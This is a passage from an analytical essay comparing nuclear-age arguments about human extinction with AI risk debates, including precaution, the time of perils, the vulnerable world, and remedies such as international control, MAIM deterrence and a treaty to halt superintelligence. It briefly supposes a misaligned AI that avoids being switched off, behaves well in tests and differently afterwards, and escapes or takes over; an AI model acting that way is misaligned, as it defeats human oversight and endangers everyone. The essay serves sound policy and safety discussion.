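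In *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, the Brazilian philosopher Henriques (2025) uses Jonas to defend Yudkowsky's 2023 call in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. Henriques argues that because AI might destroy humanity, Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast is enough to justify stopping until there is evidence to dismiss the danger. On this argument, everyone dies if the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, whereas a worldwide halt that turns out to be unnecessary sacrifices only some technological progress and commercial competition.

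This makes the choice look easier than it is. Yudkowsky's proposal included air strikes on data centres that broke the moratorium, and such a strike on a nuclear power could start a war. Henriques mentions the air strikes but does not count them among the drawbacks of stopping. The argument also leaves out people who would die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

Bostrom was already writing about those deaths in 2002. He considered a case in which humanity reaches a good posthuman future, but only after some 80 years, when nearly everyone alive today has died. He observed that for those people, the delay could itself count as an existential disaster. He left the question open because the answer depended on how much weight existing people should have compared with future ones.

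Bostrom returned to it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when superintelligence should be built if only people who already exist count. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, not to Russian roulette. In an invented example, a person has 40 years left to live but would live for another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. A 4 per cent chance of 1,000 years equals 40 expected years, so building it at once gives more expected years of life than never building it, as long as the chance of being killed is below 96 per cent.

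But the machine could also be built later, rather than never. If a short delay would make it much safer, even a person who cares only about living longer should want to wait. Bostrom's models allow for this, and under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before using it fully. His conclusions are also narrower than they may seem, because he left out future generations. In 2003 he had accepted a delay of millions of years because of how many people those generations could include.

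The comparison with surgery is also flawed because a patient decides whether to risk his own life, while the builders of a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who would refuse the operation. Jonas might also have denied that ageing is a disease that needs a cure. In his essay he suggested that a world without death would have to be almost without births, and so would lose the children who see everything for the first time. That is a reason to doubt whether living for 1,000 years would be 25 times as good as living for 40, but it is a weak answer to the parents of a child dying of cancer.

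### Does precaution forbid stopping too?

The main objection to Jonas is that his rule forbids every option, because it always gives priority to the bad forecast and every option has one. Building a superintelligence might end humanity, but so might refusing to build it, if a disease or war that the machine could have prevented then killed everyone. Good took an extreme version of this position when he wrote that survival depended on building the machine early. Enforcing a worldwide halt might also require so much surveillance that it led to the permanent tyranny Bostrom described.

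Jonas's best reply is that people can end a halt when they learn more, whereas extinction is permanent. Bostrom's own definition supports this, because stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and a pause of 10 or even 50 years need not be. But the reply works only while the halt stays reversible, so Jonas would have to insist on a fixed term, regular reviews and a government that its citizens could remove.

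Jonas would also have to say how strong the evidence for a bad forecast must be. Henriques thinks the mere possibility of destruction justifies a halt, but research can never rule out every possibility. Even LA-602, which made every assumption as dangerous as it could, left open the possibility that the air might burn in some unknown way. Henriques's standard would have forbidden every bomb test and would make any halt on AI permanent. Jonas needs a standard that a well-supported argument for safety can meet, so his rule would have to include some judgement of probability, which it was meant to avoid.

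In the remaining case, waiting is more dangerous than acting. Jonas can reply that his ban covers gambles with humanity that are meant to improve things, not a company's attempt to prevent a likely extinction by building a machine. He could therefore let the company choose whichever course was less likely to end in disaster, as Kavka recommended. The two disasters are certainly comparable, since both are extinction.

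This exception would be easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to build a dangerous machine can claim it is needed to prevent something worse. The Manhattan Project had a better claim than most, since its scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb. But Germany never came close to making one, and it had already surrendered when the scientists tested theirs. Jonas could reasonably require anyone who claims such an emergency to prove it, and to stop the work when the emergency is over.

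## Can the danger ever end?

Most of the nuclear-age writers who considered the question thought humanity would never again be safe from itself. Many writers on AI risk think humanity could become safe if it survives the next few centuries, and some expect AI itself to end the danger. The two groups disagree more sharply about this than about almost anything else.

### Anders's time of the end

Anders made the fullest argument that the danger is permanent. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he wrote that governments might stop testing bombs, but perhaps only because they already have enough. Even if they also stopped making bombs and destroyed every one, people would still know how to build them and could start again on any day, because the blueprints are "indestructible like Plato's ideas". He concluded that people cannot aim to be without the bomb and can only resolve not to use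 it, though they will always be able to.

Anders called the age that began at Hiroshima the time of the end. He also called it the last age in theses he wrote for students in Berlin in 1959, printed in Spanish in *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. In his view, humanity's ability to extinguish itself defines this age, and only extinction could take that ability away. People can prolong the time of the end, perhaps forever, but they cannot leave it. Even if they succeed in prolonging it, Anders wrote in *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, "only today would be guaranteed, never tomorrow".

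Jaspers agreed, and Bousquet quotes his view that the danger of humanity perishing by its own actions "will never vanish again". People would have to overcome it again each time, and Jaspers hoped the pressure would bring out the best in them. Schell traced the danger to scientific knowledge rather than to any government's policy. He thought nations that disarmed could still rearm, because people cannot unlearn physics.

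All three were right that the ability is permanent, but the chance of anyone using it could still fall a long way. People who know how to build a bomb still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making those takes large plants that inspectors can look for. Disarmament might therefore lengthen the time it takes to start a nuclear war from minutes to months or years.

Humanity could survive indefinitely even if the risk of extinction never reached zero, as long as the risk fell fast enough. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 6 this century and halves each century after that. Humanity's chance of surviving all those centuries would be about 70 per cent. If the risk instead stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be zero.

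### Von Neumann's answer

John von Neumann, who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a reason to expect the danger to rise. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that industrial societies had long absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory. By the 1950s, he thought, the effects of technology reached across the whole Earth, and there was no more room to spread. The bomb was only the most extreme case. He also expected people to start controlling the climate within a few decades, and to find ways of using it as a weapon.

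Von Neumann did not think governments could end the danger by banning the worst inventions, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. A ban would also have to hold everywhere. Nations would have to settle their conflicts before an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist, so they could not use the ban to settle them. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he pointed out that the revulsion after the First World War had not lasted 20 years. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure". Only relative safety was possible, and it depended on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

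This resembles Anders's view that people could hold off the danger only "by daily repeated acts", but von Neumann's problem is harder. Anders feared that people would go back to a weapon they already knew how to make, while von Neumann feared that they would keep inventing new ones. He would not have been reassured even if everyone had forgotten how to build the bomb.

He still ended hopefully, because the human species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". By his own argument this is poor evidence, because people passed the earlier tests while they still had room to expand. Also, any species that can look back on such tests must have survived them, however low its chances were.

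### The time of perils

Sagan took the opposite view in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He wrote that some newly powerful civilisations place limits on what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Ord later opened his first chapter with this passage. Parfit took a similar view in *On What Matters* (2011), where he called the present the hinge of history. He thought that if people act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will have survived its most dangerous period.

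Ord calls this period the Precipice and dates it from the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945. Anders counted from Hiroshima, three weeks later. They almost agree about when the danger began, but Ord expects it to end. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and points out that humanity could not survive many centuries at that level of risk. Either people will reduce the risk or it will destroy them, so the period must be fairly short. This is a good argument that the period will be short, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will survive it.

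### Why the later fall matters so much

The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on that ending. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model, which he takes from Ord, in which the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is r, the expected number of further centuries humanity survives is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

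At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect to survive 5 centuries on average. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century but 1 in 10,000 in each later one, the average rises to about 8,300 centuries. Humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving this century, and if it does, it can expect to survive 9,999 more, which gives 5/6 × 10,000.

The same assumption determines how much good it does to make this century safer. If the risk stays constant, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected future, because the next century is just as dangerous. Thorstad therefore thinks that pessimists who say the risk is high weaken their own claim that reducing it is enormously valuable, since a high risk that continues leaves little future to save.

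The length of the dangerous period also matters. The table applies Thorstad's model to a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk. In every row but the last, the risk per century eventually drops from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000.

| How long the risk stays at 1 in 6 | Expected centuries gained |
|---|---|
| This century only | 100 |
| 5 centuries | 48 |
| 10 centuries | 19 |
| 20 centuries | 3 |
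| 50 centuries | 0.07 |
| For ever | 0.06 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a whole year. The first should spend a great deal on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might as well enjoy the time he has.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive and living better. Thorstad allows for this, but when risk is high it makes less difference than one might expect. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century.

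A better reply is that the case for reducing risk doesn't require certainty that risk will later fall. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the risk will drop after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 1 in 6, should still value the one-point cut at about 10 centuries. Unless a fall is very unlikely, Thorstad's argument does not defeat the claim that reducing risk is hugely valuable, so the reasons for expecting a fall are important.

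### Space, wisdom and wealth

Sagan's own reason was space travel, since a catastrophe on one planet would not reach people on another. He thought every surviving civilisation had to become spacefaring. Settling other planets would protect well against asteroids and volcanoes, which are unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all the natural risks of the next century at about 1 in 10,000, so almost all of his 1 in 6 estimate of the total risk comes from things people do. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth, and he thinks people able to release a deadly disease here could probably get it to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but nobody will build them for many centuries.

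Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may grow up, and lists virtues it could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. In the case of unity, he argues, a government acting for everyone would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, slightly more than the United States' share. On his reasoning, its concern about extinction would be only about 20 times as great, but the risk has to fall more than 1,600-fold to get from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000.

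I do not think this calculation works, because unity could reduce some risks without anyone caring more. A single world government would have no rival to fight a nuclear war against, however many people it represented. It would still face accidents, terrorists and civil wars, and it might become a permanent tyranny, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

A third argument comes from economics. In a 2020 model, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that consumption creates risk and that spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger house adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under certain conditions, the risk then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

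Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a fall in risk, but objects that the most serious risks come from new technology, not consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since equipment that could deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also push one towards it. And the model describes what a society would do if it spent its money as well as possible, whereas each real country would prefer the others to pay.

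### The vulnerable world

Bostrom took up von Neumann's worry in a 2019 paper, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far by luck rather than care.

His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists in the 1930s could not have known that in advance. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials, a few people in every million would be enough to destroy cities everywhere, and no treaty between governments would stop them.

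*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post, reproduces the main definitions from Bostrom's paper. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a world in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably stop governments from harming each other, and some people would cause destruction if they could.

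Leaving that condition would require much stronger policing and global government. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and officers responding when it picks up something suspicious. He presents this as a thought experiment about what might be necessary, not as a policy to adopt now.

One contributor to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no familiar kind of government could be trusted to use mass surveillance only for its proper purpose. The contributor also argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment would work just as well against an engineered disease. This is right about disease, but neither would protect a city from a nuclear explosion. Defences have to suit a particular weapon, and the argument for mass surveillance is that nobody knows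 which weapon will come next.

Even with surveillance, people would still live in Anders's time of the end, because the knowledge would still exist and the officers would have to succeed every day, forever. If the hypothesis is true, waiting does not make the world safer either, because people keep drawing new technologies from the urn.

### Superintelligence as the way out

In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the argument, which he credits to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He does not answer it because he considers it too complicated for the space he has.

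Some AI risk writers rely heavily on one remedy, an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues what people actually want. It might design vaccines in days, detect weapons programmes, and invent defences before anyone invented the matching attack. It could also stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. This remedy depends on solving a technical problem once, while the other proposed remedies depend on people becoming wiser or more cooperative, which they do slowly if at all. It would also end the dangerous period soon, which the table shows to be very valuable.

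The difficulty is that superintelligence might end the danger but could also kill everyone. Suppose that the risk of extinction stays at 1 in 6 per century without it, and falls to 1 in 10,000 per century if people survive its creation. Then building it is worthwhile even if there is a 99 per cent chance that it kills everyone, because a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 centuries gives an expected 100 centuries, compared with 5 without it. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. The calculation leaves out the option of building superintelligence later and more safely, and it assumes that nothing else could ever reduce the risk. But it shows that a confident belief that superintelligence would end the danger could be used to justify taking extreme risks to build it.

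A single success would not be enough either. Anders's argument about blueprints applies at least as strongly to AI as to bombs. A trained AI system is a set of files that someone can copy, and although training one now takes enormous computing centres, better methods may make it cheaper. The first aligned superintelligence would therefore have to prevent dangerous copies and rivals indefinitely while staying aligned itself. A small group could rule for as long as it obeyed them, and if it obeyed nobody, people would be safe only as long as it wished them well.

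### Understanding or faith?

In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders criticised a similar hope, the belief that history is bound to improve. Christians had expected the world to end and the kingdom of God to follow. People who believed in progress still expected a kind of kingdom, but no catastrophe before it, so Anders thought they could not take seriously an end with nothing after it. He also attacked those who argued that because deterrence had worked so far, "the exam is already behind us".

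There is a strong case that the hope of technical rescue repeats this mistake. Its supporters expect science to save people from what science has made, but they can describe the rescue only in outline. An essay on Anders in The Brooklyn Rail similarly criticises geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, as an attempt to answer the disaster "by out-disastering it". Hecker argues that existential risk research turns the future into a "technological optimisation problem", in which people judge possible futures by what technology could achieve. Someone who thinks this way will probably look to a more powerful machine for a solution before considering whether to build fewer machines. Thorstad's result also gives people who care about the distant future a motive for believing in rescue, because without rescue humanity's future may last only a few centuries.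 That motive is a reason to ask them for better evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The best counterargument is that these writers take little for granted. Ord does not think progress is inevitable, since he gives humanity a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe. His view is closer to the older Christian one, in which safety may follow danger, except that nobody has promised the safety. Ord can also distinguish between levels of risk in a way that Anders could not. For Anders, a world with a 1 in 6 risk and a world with a 1 in 10,000 risk are both in the time of the end, even though people in the second could expect to last about 2,000 times as long.

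Smallpox shows why that difference matters. It killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it by 1980. Two laboratories still hold the virus, and scientists have published its genetic sequence, so nobody can promise that it will never return, but the danger is much smaller than it was in 1900. The comparison with AI is limited, because people did not invent smallpox, and a faulty vaccine cannot take over the world as a faulty AI might.

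I think the idea of a time of perils improves on Anders's view as long as its supporters treat the later fall in risk as a possibility. They share the faith he criticised when they count on that fall to justify a gamble now, as in the calculation that favours taking a 99 per cent risk of extinction.

Part of Anders's argument would hold even if a superintelligence kept people safe. Disaster would still have to be prevented again every day, but a machine would perform the daily acts he described. He would probably have objected to giving a machine that role. In 1957 he told his readers that no group could claim a monopoly of competence over actions that might end the world, and that each of them had the same right and duty to speak up.

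## Which political remedies still apply when the danger is a mind and not a weapon?

If Anders was right that people must prevent disaster again every day, they need institutions that can do it. Between 1945 and the 1970s, people who feared the bomb put their hopes in world government, international ownership of nuclear materials, deterrence, arms control treaties and mass protest. Writers on AI have revived all five, usually by comparing AI to the bomb. The comparison is more useful for some of these remedies than for others, because a dangerous AI system differs from a bomb in ways that affect how people can control it.

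### A weapon and an agent

A hydrogen bomb does nothing until a person or an accident sets it off. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by improving relations with their enemies and guarding their weapons well. A misaligned AI system, however, could cause a disaster that nobody wanted even if its owners were on good terms, because it would be acting on its own goals.

Deterrence also needs an opponent who fears losing something. Soviet leaders had cities, families and a government to lose. A misaligned system might have a reason to avoid being switched off, so in principle people could threaten it, but only while they could still switch it off. Nobody knows what else it would count as a loss.

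The bomb's only customers were governments. The AI systems that might escape control are much the same as the ones companies sell for writing software and doing research, so a government that restricts them gives up something valuable today to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Nuclear power raised a milder version of this problem, since a reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium.

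In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the chips that run AI to uranium, because both are scarce and governments can track them. The comparison works for supply, since very few factories can make the most advanced chips and most of those are in Taiwan. But physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for one, and better engineering can't reduce that to a few grams. AI has no known minimum of this kind, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips.

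Anders would have objected to treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon because, as Bousquet explains, he thought it was not a "means" to anything. People choose a means to reach some end, but a nuclear war would do far more damage than any end could justify, and would probably leave nobody to pursue further ends. If so, the bomb was never a tool under human control, and we can't use that to distinguish it from an AI that escapes control.

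Anders was right about nuclear war, but the contrast between a weapon and a mind still holds. His claim concerns what the explosion does, not what starts it, and a missile can sit in its silo for 50 years without any attempt to launch itself. Governments also used the bomb as a means to their ends by threatening to explode it. Anders's description fits an uncontrolled superintelligence better than it fits the bomb, because such a machine would not serve its makers' ends at all, even if they had built it to defeat a rival and had finished first.

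### One government for the world

In November 1945 Albert Einstein argued in *The Atlantic* that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain should found a world government, and that the United States should give it the secret of the bomb. He admitted that such a government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

Bertrand Russell also wanted a single authority with a monopoly on the most powerful weapons, and in the late 1940s he was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war to get it. He mostly argued for the threat and hoped that Stalin would give way, although he accepted that the West might have to fight. Hendrycks and colleagues slightly oversimplify his position when they write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

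Morgenthau's conversion was more surprising, because he had made his name by arguing that states will always compete for power. By the 1960s he thought only a world government could prevent nuclear war. According to Bousquet, he expected people to accept one out of a desire to survive, the same desire he had once used to explain why states fight. The weak point of his argument is that a frightened government can also keep its independence and build more missiles, as both superpowers did in the 1960s.

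World government is a better remedy for nuclear war between states than for the danger from AI. It could end the competition that makes AI developers hurry. But it could still build a misaligned superintelligence, and no other government would be left to object or try something different. If the superintelligence did work as intended, it could make permanent the tyranny that Einstein feared.

### The plan to own uranium

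In 1946 American officials tried something narrower. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs in secret, because much of the work serves both peaceful and military purposes. Their plan is usually named after Dean Acheson, who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board that wrote it.

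*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. The authority would keep surveying for new deposits, run the dangerous plants itself, and release small amounts of material to countries for peaceful uses. This was a clever way to simplify inspection. If no country could lawfully mine uranium, inspectors would not have to work out why somebody was mining it, because the mine itself would be a violation.

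The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

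The Soviet government objected to losing its veto and to letting in foreign inspectors. It also objected to the order of events, because it would have to abandon its own bomb project at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. A forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American half of the bargain a "pinky promise". The Soviet delegate proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone agreed on inspections, and the Americans refused. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

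Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two more at Bikini in July 1946, while the delegates were still negotiating. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. Their abstract, quoted in part in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), concludes that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that some of the support can be fragile and insincere.

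The closest AI version is a single international laboratory that alone may build the most powerful systems. Its supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Baruch Plan. It suits AI better than most nuclear remedies do because it controls an activity instead of relying on good intentions. As with the rule about mines, if only one laboratory may train systems above a certain size, any other training run that large is a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with the result.

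The obstacles are larger now than in 1946, however. No company then had a uranium business worth defending against the Authority, whereas an AI authority would have to take over the main work of some of the richest companies in the world. Delegates in 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may do no such visible harm before governments try to control them. Lilienthal's board, which included Oppenheimer, could tell which steps led to a bomb. An international AI laboratory would have to build its systems without knowing how to make them safe, so it might cause the disaster itself.

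### Inspectors without ownership

Governments settled for a weaker agency in 1957, when they founded the IAEA. Countries declare their nuclear material, inspectors check that none has gone missing, and the agency reports suspected cheating to the Security Council. It cannot close a plant, and it does not own the world's uranium deposits, as the Authority would have.

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict how companies used them. The next month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured the idea.

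The record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is encouraging. Beard and Bronson report that in 1963 President Kennedy expected perhaps 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. By some estimates as many as 56 countries have been able to start a weapons programme, but only ten have built a bomb, and one, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Inspections were not the only reason, because many of the countries that never built a bomb were under American or Soviet protection and had little use for one. Nearly all governments and companies, however, would find better AI useful.

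The inspectors' task would also be different. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and compare it with the amount a country has declared. An AI inspector can count chips, but that does not show what goals a system has learned, and a system that behaves well in a test might behave differently afterwards. An agency could therefore enforce a limit on size, or a complete stop, more reliably than it could certify that a particular system was safe.

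### From assured destruction to assured malfunction

Deterrence was the remedy the nuclear powers actually relied on. Thomas Schelling worked on how to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be suicidal. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, studied how a nuclear war might be fought, and later described escalation as a ladder with dozens of rungs between a quarrel and all-out war.

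Kahn also imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would automatically set off enough bombs to kill everyone if the enemy crossed a fixed line. He thought it would meet most of the tests of a good deterrent, because it was frightening and certain to respond. But he rejected it because nobody could control it once it had started. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would be unacceptable for the same reason.

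Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to deter each other from building a superintelligence, rather than try to deter the machine itself. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tries to dominate the others with a superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

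They set out a ladder of their own:

1. Spies find out what a rival's project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training.
3. Open cyberattacks damage its power supply or cooling.
4. Missiles hit its data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme, as its model for secret sabotage of AI projects. To keep deterrence by sabotage stable, the paper proposes that states build large data centres far from cities, agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, and promise not to bury data centres where missiles cannot reach them. The last proposal follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other.

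Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD) in when the threat is carried out. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, when it can no longer save anyone. That makes the threat hard to believe, but if the enemy does believe it, nobody has to carry it out. States would sabotage an AI project before it caused a disaster, and they would benefit from doing so. The threat is therefore easy to believe, but they would probably carry it out repeatedly. In this respect MAIM resembles Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor more than the Cold War stand-off. Some historians think that raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger nuclear programme in secret.

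A state also has to know when to act. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a training run may look much the same from outside whether it will produce a slightly better product or a machine that can redesign itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats stability as dependent on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. States could improve both abilities, for example by allowing inspections.

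Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that MAIM could last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build dangerous systems without the huge data centres that make good targets. If defences against hackers improved first, states could threaten each other only with missiles. A state might then fire on a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was hiding an advanced system there. As with any deterrent, the threat can restrain leaders only if they believe in the danger, and a single leader who does not is enough for it to fail. The two philosophers add that states competing in this way would want AI systems that are good at defeating opponents, and such systems may be especially likely to seek power.

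They do not reject deterrence altogether. A race could also lead to nuclear war, and a few years' delay might be enough for researchers to make progress on alignment. But it seems that MAIM might at most delay the building of a dangerous machine, and if one were built anyway, the threats would not restrain it.

### A treaty to stop

The superpowers replaced parts of their rivalry with agreed rules. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate on survival. Those agreements did little to shrink existing arsenals, but each side could check the other's compliance by photographing its missile silos from satellites.

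Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. Under their treaty, governments would gather the most powerful chips in places that international observers can monitor. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. The treaty would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. If a country outside the treaty built an unmonitored data centre and ignored warnings, the members would have to be ready to destroy the centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

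A simple calculation shows why the proposal would limit research as well as chips. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two thirds each year, it would take about 1,200 chips after four years and fewer than eight after nine. On these assumptions, a treaty that only counted chips would fail within a decade. But banning research is much harder than counting chips, because a new method may fit in a few pages, and the people who find it may be trying to make a harmless program cheaper.

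The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has one advantage over nuclear arms control. A country might gain by secretly keeping extra missiles, but if they are right, a country that secretly built a superintelligence would destroy itself. A leader who agreed with them would not want to cheat, but many leaders may not agree. One who put the risk at 10 per cent, and expected to rule the world if the disaster didn't happen, might be tempted, so the treaty still needs inspectors and force.

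Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the idea of a voluntary halt because armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger one. They also argue that without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Guterres similarly warned in September 2026 that isolated, unverifiable and uneven pauses will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

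This is a strong argument against voluntary pauses, but Yudkowsky and Soares propose an enforced treaty. Their plan is closer to MAIM than either side's language suggests, since both would end with governments prepared to bomb a data centre. Under the treaty, countries would agree beforehand on what is forbidden and verify compliance together, whereas under MAIM each would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. A shared rule makes a mistaken attack less likely, but to get one, countries would have to settle who gives up what first, which Baruch failed to do.

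### "If we do not build it, a rival will"

Any plan for restraint has to address the fear that others will not restrain themselves. In 1939 Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible, and that a single one carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port. They were worried about Germany, where chemists had discovered fission the previous December and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, was still working. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found evidence that no German bomb existed. Fear of a German bomb was therefore a good reason to start the Manhattan Project but not to finish it, yet nearly all the scientists carried on.

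The missile gap was mostly imaginary. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians, including Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, said the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, fewer than the United States. Kennedy's government still expanded the American force, which had 1,000 missiles of one type alone by the late 1960s. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, built hundreds more to catch up.

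The argument for an AI race has the same form. American AI executives have said that democracies must develop the most powerful systems before authoritarian states do, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. The first column gives the payoffs to one state as supporters of racing see them, and only the order of the numbers matters. The second gives Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own estimate, which allows for the danger of losing control and the chance that the winner could not dominate anyone.

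| What happens | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the second, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. This improves the prospects for an agreement, but racing is still never the worse choice, because a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. For restraint to be the better choice when the rival also holds back, racing alone would have to score less than 3. That is plausible if a hurried project could easily lose control of its machine, but supporters of racing dispute this.

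Much therefore depends on whether the rival is racing. In July 2025 the two philosophers thought that no race between states had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor its known spending supported the claim that it was racing. This evidence can quickly go out of date, because a government can change its plans in months, and American talk of winning a race gives China a reason to start one. Companies were already competing hard with each other in 2025, and they did not need a foreign enemy to do so.

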